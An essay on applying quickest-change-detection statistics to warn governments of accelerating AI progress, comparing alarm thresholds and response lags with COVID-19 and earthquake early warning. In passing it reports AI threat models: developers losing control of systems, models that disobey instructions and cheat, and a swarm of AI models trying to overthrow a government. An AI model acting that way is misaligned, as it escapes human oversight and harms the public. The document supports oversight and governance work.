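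Gomez and colleagues' proposal is more specific, but it covers incidents rather than the pace of progress. They would check each incident against eight criteria in turn, then escalate it, which means that governments need to coordinate internationally, issue an alert, which means sharing information or offering support, or discard it. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a developer's loss of control over its system, for example, leads to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues justify this for cases where there is little time to intervene and severe, irreversible harm is likely without intervention. A high cost of delay lowers the cutoff in Shiryaev's model for much the same reason.

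They tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. One of the discarded incidents was an alleged ricin poisoning plot that Indian authorities disrupted without confirming that AI had played any part. Under the framework, assessors record how confident they are that AI was a cause, but they do not turn that confidence into a probability or weigh it against the consequences of being wrong. A system with several alarm levels could have kept such a case open with a low-effort request for more information.

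The trial also can't show how often the rules would raise a false alarm, because it covers only ten hand-picked incidents. The paper's main concern is under-detection, and neither it nor IFP's report gives an error rate for its triggers.

Gomez and colleagues come closest to change detection when they discuss harms that are always present at a low level, such as psychological harm from chatbots. An alarm triggered by any such harm would sound permanently, so they propose watching for an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution, as banks do with fraud losses. CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule detect such changes, but both need a baseline, and Gomez and colleagues warn that there are too few recorded AI incidents to establish one. An official watching a capability index also has a short baseline, though a new reading arrives every quarter.

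### Models of when to stop building

Optimal stopping has also been used to study when AI developers should stop building, rather than when an observer should believe a signal. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose when to stop for good. The more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits, and the risk ends only when both have stopped. Everyone knows how large the risk is, so there is no signal to interpret. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where another step would raise its profits proportionally less than it raises the risk, even if its rival stood still. Competition can still move that point much later, from about 1 unit of development time to 3.5 in one numerical example. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, neither firm may ever stop, and disaster is then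 certain. If it travels fast, they stop later than they should by an amount of the same order as the delay in the news. But faster news is not always better, because it also gives each firm a reason to wait until it has seen the other stop. The official could therefore also use evaluators inside the companies to confirm that a rival has stopped.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch an AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of people alive today. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but about 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful launch would prevent most such deaths. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching at once would be better than never launching as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%. Once he allows for delay, many versions of the model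 favour reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years while safety work on the finished system progresses fastest. One version is close to Shiryaev's, because the risk is unknown and safety tests gradually reveal it. The best launch time then depends on the test results, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and more safety work if it keeps failing. But the belief being updated in this version is about how dangerous a system is, whereas the official's is about whether progress has sped up. The result also depends heavily on leaving out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe and little from a delay. Bostrom also notes that old and ill people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people. They would also lose most from a needless restriction on training, so even members of the public with identical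 beliefs could reasonably want different cutoffs.

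## How a fast takeoff shortens the time left to act

An alarm helps only if a government still has time to act on it. The condition is

detection delay + response lag < useful window.

The *response lag* is the time from the alarm until a measure takes effect. The *useful window* runs from the change point until the measure would no longer help. Both depend on the measure. Officials can demand data within days, and the answers stay useful for a long time. Protecting a model's weights may take years and does not help once someone has stolen them.

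A faster takeoff (the period in which AI progress speeds up) shortens the time left to act if the danger depends on how far AI has advanced rather than on the date. Suppose a restriction on training helps only if it takes effect before AI has made 16 quarters' worth of progress at the old pace. That leaves eight quarters if the pace doubles and less than five months if it rises tenfold.

### A quicker alarm, but more progress lost

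Speed also helps in one way, because a larger acceleration is easier to detect. In the standard example, a reading adds an average of 0.78 to CUSUM's running total after a doubling, 2.3 after a tripling and 5.5 after a fivefold rise. The last figure is about twice the 20-year threshold of 2.76, and one reading after a fivefold rise is almost always enough to cross it.

At that point the delay stops falling. If the pace changes at the start of a quarter, the official learns nothing until the quarter ends, and progress continues at the new speed in the meantime. The table measures progress in quarters' worth at the old pace and assumes a response lag of two quarters:

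| Pace after the change | Detection delay | Progress before the alarm | Progress before the response takes effect | Useful window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 4.1 quarters | 8 | 12 | 8 quarters |
| Triple | 1.7 quarters | 5 | 11 | 5.3 quarters |
| Fivefold | 1 quarter | 5 | 15 | 3.2 quarters |
| Tenfold | 1 quarter | 10 | 30 | 1.6 quarters |

The least progress happens before the alarm when the new pace is about four times the old one. That progress would have taken a little under five quarters at the old pace. The rule needs several readings to detect a smaller speedup, and as the speedup grows beyond fourfold, more and more progress happens during the single quarter of waiting.

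If the window is 16 quarters' worth of progress at the original pace, the response on average arrives in time when the pace doubles or triples, barely in time when it rises fivefold, and far too late when it rises tenfold. After a doubling, the lag leaves six quarters for detection, and roughly one doubling in six takes longer than that to detect.

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate in October 2025. If so, Anthropic had made about 25 months of progress at the earlier rate by the time METR reported the change 13 months later, and the response lag only started then.

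### What a government can change

An official worried about a fast takeoff could lower the alarm threshold, read the index monthly, or cut the response lag to one month. The next table compares how much progress occurs before the response takes effect under each option, again measured in quarters of progress at the old pace.

| Change to the system | Double | Triple | Fivefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
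| None | 12 | 11 | 15 | 30 |
| Threshold lowered to one false alarm in 2 years | 7 | 9 | 15 | 30 |
| Monthly readings | 12 | 11 | 14 | 24 |
| Lag cut to one month | 9 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Monthly readings and a one-month lag | 9 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Lowering the threshold is the best single change if the pace doubles. At five or ten times the old pace, it doesn't help because the first reading already passes the higher threshold. The government still gets ten times as many false alarms. A shorter lag helps at every pace. Monthly readings help most when the takeoff is very fast and the lag is already short.

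The monthly figures assume that a month's gain has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 3 for a quarter's. If monthly gains were as noisy as quarterly ones, detecting a tenfold rise would take about 2.4 months instead of one, and most of the benefit of measuring monthly would disappear.

Public indexes can't easily supply good monthly readings because they depend on when companies release models. People inside the companies see new models sooner, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Another possible measure is perplexity, which tracks how badly a model predicts text. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how its models' pretraining perplexity has improved over time and proposed perplexity as a measure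 for pacing development. A company can calculate it during training, before a release, but better text prediction doesn't translate directly into a given gain in capability.

The lag may be the harder problem. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) drew up safeguards after a two-day workshop with 20 experts and estimated that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Defending model weights against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort, and governments might need new legal powers before they could intervene quickly. If the pace of progress doubles, two years of preparation take as long as 16 quarters' worth of progress at the old pace. In the example, that would use up the whole window even if the alarm sounded on the day the pace changed.

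Only the work left to do after the alarm counts towards the lag, so a government can shorten the lag by starting earlier, for example at a lower step of the escalation ladder. After a doubling, the cutoff for demanding data triggers about 1.7 quarters after the change, and the cutoff for restricting training after 3.9. If officials begin drafting the restriction at the lower cutoff and need two quarters, they finish just before the higher cutoff triggers. This saves about four quarters' worth of progress at the old pace. After a tenfold rise, starting at the lower cutoff saves nothing, because the first reading passes every cutoff. A government therefore has to prepare its response to a very fast takeoff before any alarm.

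### When the pace keeps rising

So far the pace of AI progress has risen once and stayed at the new level. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement would speed up the next. GovAI's September paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, estimates how fast this could happen. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports the estimate as a tenfold rise in the pace of progress in about a year and a half if nothing holds the process back. A year's progress would then take about five weeks.

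Suppose the pace of the standard example rises smoothly in this way, by about 47% a quarter. Without noise, the official sees this:

| Quarter | Average pace, as a multiple of the old one | Gain | CUSUM total | Progress so far, in old quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 0.45 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 2.21 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 5.89 (alarm) | 9.5 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 21.2 | | 15.1 |
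| 6 | 8.3 | 31.1 | response takes effect | 23.5 |

The first quarter looks ordinary, and the alarm comes after a year. If the signal is noisy, the alarm comes by the end of the third quarter about half the time. When it comes after a year, progress during the two-quarter lag before the response equals 14 quarters at the ordinary pace, more than in the year before the alarm. If the window for acting closes after 16 quarters' worth of progress, the response comes about one quarter too late.

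A lower threshold now helps again. If it allows one false alarm in two years, the alarm comes after the third quarter and the response takes effect after the fifth, which saves 8.3 quarters' worth of progress. Cutting the lag by a quarter saves the same amount, because either change lets the government avoid the last and fastest quarter.

How the pace rises depends on the *generation time*, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats it as a pivotal but neglected parameter. Suppose the first round of improvement takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into six months. The equations would give infinite capability by that date, called a vertical asymptote, and the official would get at most two quarterly readings first. If no round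 can take less than three months, the pace can keep rising, but there is no such date. According to Exame, training a large model takes three months or more.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that a vertical asymptote is harder to reach than recent economics models suggest. It also highlights growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. This is somewhat reassuring about how many readings the official will get, but with such growth, the time to act could still run out before a slow response takes effect.

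The evidence itself also builds up differently when the pace keeps moving. After a single doubling, information accumulates at a steady rate. If the pace instead rises by another 3.75 points every quarter, the information in each reading grows with the square of the time since the change, and the total with its cube, as in Li and colleagues' test for accelerating ideas:

total information after n quarters ≈ 0.26n³.

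Under the first-order law, the accumulated evidence must reach ln(80), or about 4.4, to limit false alarms to one in 20 years, which takes about 2.6 quarters. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 0.4 of a quarter, compared with 2.9 quarters when the pace doubles just once. The calculation is most accurate when false alarms are very rare, and it assumes that the official knows how the pace will rise. A government that expects a runaway process therefore loses little time by strictly limiting false alarms and far more by responding slowly.

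### Penalties that compound

Shiryaev's rule charges the same penalty for every quarter of delay. Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, replaced this with a penalty that can compound. If each quarter of delay costs β times as much as the one before, m quarters cost

1 + β + β² + … = (β^m − 1)/(β − 1).

With β = 1.2, the penalty is 5.4 for a delay of four quarters, 16.5 for eight and 39.6 for twelve. Halme and Koivunen note that values of β just above or below 1 give the ordinary linear penalty. A value well below 1 describes damage that levels off.

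Poor solved two versions of the problem. The first sets a minimum for the mean time between false alarms and minimises the worst-case exponential penalty for delay. The best rule is CUSUM with ln β added to each log-likelihood ratio. In the standard example, β = 1.2 adds 0.18 to each reading. To keep false alarms at one in 20 years, the threshold has to rise from 2.76 to about 3.4, and the average delay after a doubling goes from 4.1 to 4.2 quarters. Ordinary CUSUM is already the best rule for reducing average delay, but the new rule makes very long delays rarer, and those incur the largest penalties when the penalty compounds.

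The second version replaces the linear penalty in Shiryaev's problem with the exponential one and lets the number of false alarms vary. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) finds, for a continuous-time version, that a compounding penalty leads to an earlier alarm than a linear one. A government that thinks the harm from delay compounds should therefore accept more false alarms than Shiryaev's linear rule would produce.

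The posterior probability of change is no longer enough to apply the best rule, because the added penalty from waiting one more quarter depends on how long ago the change happened, which the official can't observe. For an exponential penalty, tracking one extra running number is enough. This number is like the odds of a change, but it gives more weight to early change points by multiplying the evidence for them by β each quarter. For penalties of other shapes, the 2026 paper shows that there may be no finite set of running numbers that is enough.

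Later work extends the second version. Beibel's *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay* (2000) solved it for continuous readings and got more explicit results. *Bayesian Sequential Detection with Phase-Distributed Change Time and Nonlinear Penalty* (2010) shows that Poor's problem is a special case of risk-sensitive control, a branch of control theory that penalises large losses disproportionately. The paper also lets the change arrive through a series of hidden stages instead of at a constant rate. That seems to describe AI research better, since companies might automate coding first, then experiments and finally the choice of what to study.

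An exponential penalty can also grow so fast that its expected value is infinite. After a doubling, the chance that the 20-year CUSUM rule still hasn't detected the change falls by about a third with each further quarter. If the penalty for delay grows by more than roughly half each quarter, it outpaces that decline, and the expected penalty is infinite. The pace in the example above rises by 47% a quarter, close to that limit, but the readings there become more informative as the losses grow, so very long delays hardly ever happen. Poor's basic problem leaves this out because it assumes that the readings keep the same distribution after the change. The official would need a rule that accounts for both the growing penalty and the increasingly informative readings.

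### How fast a takeoff might be

The tenfold estimate depends on when the 18 months begin. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that some models give this result after AI research has been fully automated, a condition that Exame does not mention. The difference matters to the official because, in Qubit's account, full automation would come first, and a government with access to the companies could look for it directly. Without that condition, the 18 months might already have begun, although Exame also reports the authors' view that the explosion has not started and that the newest systems are probably approaching the tipping point.

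The estimate is based on how much AI could enlarge the research workforce. The leading companies employ a few thousand researchers. Once AI matches an expert, one company's existing computing power could run the equivalent of millions more. According to GovAI's summary, preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation. Exame lists obstacles that the authors acknowledge, including models that disobey instructions and cheat, and shortages of data and computing power.

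Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI that can meaningfully replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. This prediction covers all technology, not only AI software, so it can't be converted into a pace for an AI index. But it suggests that a government would face many decisions at once, which would lengthen the lag for each.

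The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, gives typical dates of May 2031 for AI that automates coding and July 2034 for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026). The gap of more than three years would leave a good deal of time to act after the first milestone. The model assumed that electricity, data centres and chip supply would slow progress.

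The project shortened its forecasts sharply after METR's study of Anthropic. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the project's November 2026 update, in which all its forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had previously given a median of about 2030 for the superhuman researcher.

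A three-year shift in forecasts after one report shows how much they depend on a few recent data points. If METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But METR's estimate of the speed-up is very uncertain, and a small difference in how quickly the pace rises has a large effect on the predicted date. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR said it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the study. thezvi thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

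In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam expects no explosion soon. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects progress to be very fast compared with that of almost any other technology. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

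### Prepare, slow down or keep watching

One group wants governments to prepare their responses now and use them when the evidence justifies it. In *Import AI 473*, Clark summarises "Freedom of Action", a strategy from the US research organisation RAND. RAND argues that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, since nobody knows which course is best. GovAI proposes several such options, including emergency plans and tools for checking compliance with an international agreement that nobody has yet signed.

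Supporters of this position can accept that a takeoff may be fast, as long as preparation shortens the response lag enough. But the preparations have their own risks. According to Exame, the September authors warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

The second group wants developers to slow down before any alarm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay of 12 September that the industry should slow its work so that safety measures can catch up, ETV Bharat reports. Pachocki called for "extreme caution" in a post and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The July letter from AI company employees is harder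 to place because it asks for the means to pace research, which both groups want.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board speaking for himself, says developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management needed to slow or stop later. He thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Mother Jones calls the fear that a government could fall within six months an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years.

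Christiano and his allies think the useful window may be shorter than the lag alone, so even instant detection would come too late. Slowing AI development gives governments time to shorten the lag while AI advances less. If preparations take two years, AI makes 16 quarters' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, if that pace has doubled, but only four if it has halved. A slowdown works only if the main developers take part. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. A slowdown is also sure to have drawbacks, whereas an alarm system has large ones only when an alarm sounds.

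Naam's position implies a much longer window. If the pace rises gently or levels off, a detection delay of a year is tolerable and the government can build its response after the alarm. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report on CSET's July 2025 workshop, describe three ways this could happen:

- Research could become increasingly automated, but each advance might yield too little to drive the next one.
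- Tasks that AI can't do, such as devising whole research programmes, could hold back everything else.
- Researchers could keep finding new kinds of work that only people can do, so that progress is fast but people remain central to it.

Even after AI companies fully automate their research, large effects outside the companies will lag if the AI systems need a lot of new data or slow real-world experiments before they can do much in other fields. Toner and colleagues think this lag could give governments time to respond. It would lengthen the useful window without changing the pace of the index.

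More readings may not settle which group is right. Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away evidence against it. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress blames limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software that developers will soon fix. When AI automates more research tasks, the person who expects slow progress replies that those were the easy ones. The most informative evidence may also arrive last, because AI may show little sign of doing the hardest research tasks until shortly before full automation.

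METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) found a similar split. Experts thought a threefold acceleration would become more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, were much more sceptical even then. The study predates this year's evidence, but it suggests people could agree that AI can automate research and still disagree about how much faster progress would become.

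The CSET workshop concluded that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. A stopping rule, however, only has to detect a change that has already happened. It can't show whether a doubling will last, fade or become the first stage of a tenfold rise. An official who waits to find out may run out of time to act.

For takeoffs that are too fast for any alarm, the choice of whether to slow down therefore depends on a probability that no one can estimate from the readings. Suppose a government puts the chance of such a takeoff in the next year at 5%, and a slowdown would halve it. The slowdown is worthwhile if the catastrophe caused by the takeoff would be more than 40 times as bad as the slowdown. If the government puts the chance at 0.1%, the catastrophe would have to be more than 2,000 times as bad. Some people think it would be, and for them even the lower figure justifies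 slowing down. Others doubt that a slowdown would halve the risk, since a developer that ignored it could take the lead.

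## Epidemic and earthquake warnings: the same trade in practice

Epidemics and earthquakes happen often enough for researchers to test their warning rules on many real events, but AI progress has only one clear acceleration on which to try a stopping rule.

### Detecting the second wave of COVID-19

In the summer of 2020, after the first wave of COVID-19 had receded, governments had to decide when rising case counts justified new restrictions. In *Decision support for the quickest detection of critical COVID-19 phases*, Braca, Gaglione and colleagues (2021) applied a version of CUSUM to this decision, using Johns Hopkins University's daily case counts for 14 countries. They divided each day's new cases by the previous day's. The epidemic shrinks while the average ratio is below 1 and grows exponentially while it is above 1, so the change point is the day the average rises past 1.

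Ordinary CUSUM requires a guess about how fast cases will grow, and growth varied a lot. It was between 6% and 40% a day in the first wave and between 1% and 6% in the second. The researchers therefore replaced the guess with the growth observed on each day. Their rule, called MAST (mean-agnostic sequential test), keeps a running total:

T(n) = max(0, T(n−1) ± (ratio − 1)² / 2σ²).

The sign is plus when the ratio is above 1 and minus when it is below. The standard deviation of the ratio, σ, averaged 0.025 across the countries. With that value, a day of 5% growth adds 2.0 to the total, a day of 1% growth adds 0.08, and a day on which cases fall by 2% subtracts 0.32.

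*Quickest Detection of COVID-19 Pandemic Onset* (Braca, Gaglione and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, compared the two rules in simulations. CUSUM was faster when the growth rate was constant and known, and MAST was faster when it varied. The second comparison was rather favorable to MAST, because growth was up to ten times as fast as the CUSUM rule assumed.

On the real data, with one false alarm every 27 years, the average detection delay ranged from about 3 days in the Netherlands to just under 20 in Spain. These are some of the alarm dates in 2020:

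| Country | Alarm | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| United States, second wave | 6 June | about 4 days |
| France | 7 July | under 20 days |
| United Kingdom | 11 July | under 6 days |
| Italy | 18 July | about 3 days |
| Germany | 19 July | under 13 days |
| United States, third wave | 10 September | about 4 days |

Italy adopted severe measures only at the beginning of November, 15 weeks after its alarm. At 3% growth a day, daily cases grow more than 20-fold in 15 weeks. Even tightening the limit on false alarms to one in 2.7 million years would have delayed the alarm by only nine days, to 27 July.

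### Where the 15 weeks went

Statistical uncertainty accounts for about three days of the delay in Italy, and reporting accounts for more. Health authorities sometimes published thousands of old cases on a single day, so Braca and colleagues averaged the counts over 21 days. Each day's average includes counts from later days, which nobody would have had at the time. If the 21 days are centred on each day, an official running the rule live would have had to wait about ten more days, until roughly 28 July. Braca and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest filters that use only past data.

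Hospital figures needed no smoothing, but they start to rise later than case counts because people go to hospital some time after they fall ill. The rule would therefore not have raised an alarm from hospital figures until 10 August. Case counts gave an alarm 23 days earlier in the retrospective test, but perhaps only 13 days earlier in live use.

The remaining 14 weeks or so came from the government's decisions. That delay wasn't necessarily all a mistake, because the rule detects that cases have started to grow even if there are still very few, and a government might reasonably begin with mild measures. Braca and colleagues accept that the timing of restrictions depends on many social factors. Their 2020 paper describes a version with an upper and a lower boundary for the growth ratio. The upper could depend on how soon hospitals would fill up, and the lower on how long people can endure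 restrictions.

The false-alarm rates are less certain than the dates. The researchers estimated the average ratios from the completed series and extrapolated the rarest rates from simulations of more frequent alarms. The rates also depend on how quickly cases were falling before the wave. If cases had stayed flat, the running total would not have tended to fall, and a threshold of 10 would have produced a false alarm roughly every six months.

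Another way to handle unknown growth is to design CUSUM for the smallest change worth detecting. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) tested this on early COVID-19 case counts from Allegheny and St Louis counties in the United States. The rule was set to detect a rise from an average of one case a day to two, with a mean time to false alarm of more than 1,000 days. It detected the outbreak within a week in both counties because the real rise was much larger. But the data for the quiet period before the outbreak were artificial (zeros with random noise added), so this was an easier test than a real influenza season would be.

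### Daily counts and quarterly readings

An official watching AI can also track data that changes early, as epidemic monitoring does. Case counts rise before hospital admissions, and measures of automated research inside companies may rise before public capability scores. The Italian dates also support shortening the response lag, because severe measures came 15 weeks after the alarm, and instant detection would have raised the alarm only about three days earlier.

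Epidemiologists can detect a change faster than the official tracking AI can. If cases go from shrinking by 1.6% a day to growing by 1.6% a day, and the noise matches Braca and colleagues' average, one day's count provides as much information as a quarter's data in the standard example. Reading the AI index every day wouldn't close this gap, because developers release frontier models only every few weeks.

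Epidemics also have a natural boundary. A reproduction number above 1 means exponential growth in any country and any year, so nobody has to estimate a normal pace. The reproduction number for AI self-improvement has the same boundary, but no one can yet measure it reliably, so the official has to compare the current pace with an earlier one estimated from a few years of data.

Squaring each day's growth would be risky on an AI index because one remarkable model could trigger an alarm even more easily than with CUSUM. In the standard example, with the boundary at 5.625 points, a single gain of 20 would add 11.5 to MAST's total, almost twice as much as to CUSUM's.

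Epidemics recur, so researchers can adjust their rules. Braca and colleagues restarted the test after the second American wave and used it on the third, and they could also compare 14 countries in the same year. Counting cases doesn't slow a virus, whereas an AI company can respond to monitoring by delaying a release or withholding a score. Case counts still depend on human behaviour. If testing consistently finds one infection in five, the ratio is unaffected, but if testing expands by 2% a day, a stable epidemic appears to grow by 2% a day. Changing the mix of benchmarks in an AI index can distort it in a similar way.

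### Why the places that shake hardest get the least warning

Earthquake early warning starts after an earthquake has begun. Sensors near the fault detect the first waves, and a computer sends alerts that travel faster than the shaking. People may have a few seconds to get under a desk.

Strong shaking is hard to warn of. Close to the fault, it arrives almost at once. Further away, only a very large earthquake shakes the ground hard, and such an earthquake takes time to grow and looks the same as a small one at the start.

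Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated the longest warning that physics allows, assuming a system with no processing delay that can recognise an earthquake's size halfway through its growth. They measured shaking as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity, with 2% felt as light shaking and 20% as very strong. The table combines three of their examples with their figure of 3.5 kilometres a second for the waves that usually carry the strong shaking:

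| Distance | Shaking to warn of | Magnitude required | Earliest alert | Shaking arrives | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 2% of g | 5 | 0.5 seconds | 7 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| 100 km | 2% of g | 6.7 | 4 seconds | 29 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 65 km | 10% of g | 8 | 18 seconds | 19 seconds | less than 1 second |

At 65 kilometres from the earthquake, an alert for strong shaking isn't justified until the earthquake is on course to reach magnitude 8, and by then the waves have almost arrived.

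Minson and colleagues also simulated an unusually favourable case, a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and spreads south towards San Francisco. After 20 seconds it has reached magnitude 7, and the expected shaking in the city is 2% of g. An alert at that level gives residents 48 seconds of warning. Waiting until the expected shaking reaches 20% of g delays the alert to about 67 seconds and leaves only 8 seconds of warning. But most earthquakes that reach magnitude 7 there would stop before they threatened the city, so the early alert would usually be unnecessary.

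Eight seconds of warning may be enough to take cover. Minson and colleagues give the example of a user who needs three seconds to act and a system that needs two to process the data, so a warning shorter than five seconds is useless to that user. A warning about AI must also leave enough time to process the data and act, but the window is measured in quarters rather than seconds.

Later studies mostly support these limits. *Investigating the potential effectiveness of earthquake early warning across Europe* considered alerts only for shaking of at least 10% of g, and found that fewer than 1% of sites would typically get any warning. Better magnitude estimates can help somewhat. *Improving the Rapidity of Magnitude Estimation for Earthquake Early Warning Systems* used the first waves more efficiently in the warning system for Japan's high-speed trains, which reduced missed warnings by about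 21% on past data.

Lowering the alert threshold doesn't produce earlier alerts everywhere. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the magnitude 7.8 earthquake of February 2023 in Türkiye with three thresholds. Very close to the epicentre, all three produced alerts at almost the same time. Similarly, if the pace of AI progress rises tenfold, the first reading passes every threshold, so a lower one wouldn't alert the official any sooner.

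### When most alerts should be false

Waiting for a high probability of damage would be a poor policy even if an earthquake's final size were known at once. Shaking at a given place often differs from the forecast by a factor of two. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated 10 million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of g. A system that sent alerts only when damage was more likely than not would miss 72% of damaging earthquakes, because small earthquakes are so common that the few with unexpectedly strong shaking outnumber the large ones.

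The best threshold depends on r, the cost of the damage that an alert could prevent divided by the cost of taking action. Their formula for the share of losses avoided can be written as

losses avoided = share of damaging earthquakes caught × (1 − 1/(r × share of alerts that are correct)).

The table applies it to their simulation:

| Alert if the probability of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Losses avoided, r = 100 | Losses avoided, r = 5 | Losses avoided, r = 2 |
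|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% | −116% |

A negative figure means that the user would be better off without the system. When damage costs 100 times as much as the action, the user should accept that about four alerts in five will be false, but the same alerts do more harm than good when the damage costs only twice as much.

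The general rule is to act when the probability of damage exceeds 1/r, which is 1% when r is 100 and 50% when r is 2. This rule is simpler than Shiryaev's because the user has no time to wait for another reading. Getting under a desk takes a few seconds, so almost everyone should do it even when the probability of damage is very low. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, and Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning suits power plants. Train operators fall in between because they can slow down and then resume normal speed.

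### The record of ShakeAlert

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system for the West Coast, has a public alert threshold of magnitude 4.5, deliberately set below the level at which damage is likely. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviews its results from October 2019 to September 2023. The system identified 95 events at or above the threshold, and 94 were real earthquakes. Seven counted as false under its internal rules, but six of those were real earthquakes that it had placed in the wrong location. Three others counted as missed because their locations were more than 100 kilometres off, and the system produced no result for another four.

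The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* gives different totals for the same period, with 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes. It counts five earthquakes as missed because the system underestimated their magnitude. An AI alarm's error rate would depend on similar choices, such as whether an alarm for a 1.5-fold speed-up counts as false when the rule was designed to detect a doubling.

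ShakeAlert can also work well in a large earthquake. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, the maximum warning before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds, depending on location.

In December 2025, phones in the San Francisco Bay Area sounded for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that the likely cause was a faulty power system at one monitoring station. Five members of Congress wrote to complain about the false alarm, which had nothing to do with the threshold. A mean time to false alarm calculated from random noise does not account for such failures. AI measurements are also subject to them, as METR's curve-fitting mistake showed, so an official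 should check the data before escalating on a surprising reading.

People seem more forgiving of unnecessary alerts when there has been a real earthquake. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in northern California triggered alerts for more than a million people, according to *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (CBS News). The first estimate of its magnitude was too high, so the alerts reached Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said she would rather receive an unnecessary alert than miss one that mattered.

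### From seconds to quarters

The rule for choosing an alert threshold also applies to AI. On the escalation ladder, a demand for data is like getting under a desk, and a restriction on training is more like a reactor shutdown. The comparison also shows why waiting for certainty is a bad policy for a growing danger, because the evidence becomes convincing only when little time is left.

But people find out within a minute whether an earthquake alert was necessary. Minson and colleagues suggest that unnecessary alerts may even serve as drills. After a false alarm about AI, the official might need a year of readings to confirm that nothing had changed, and any restrictions would burden companies in the meantime. However, the official has time for people to review each alarm before anyone acts on it, which earthquake warning doesn't allow.

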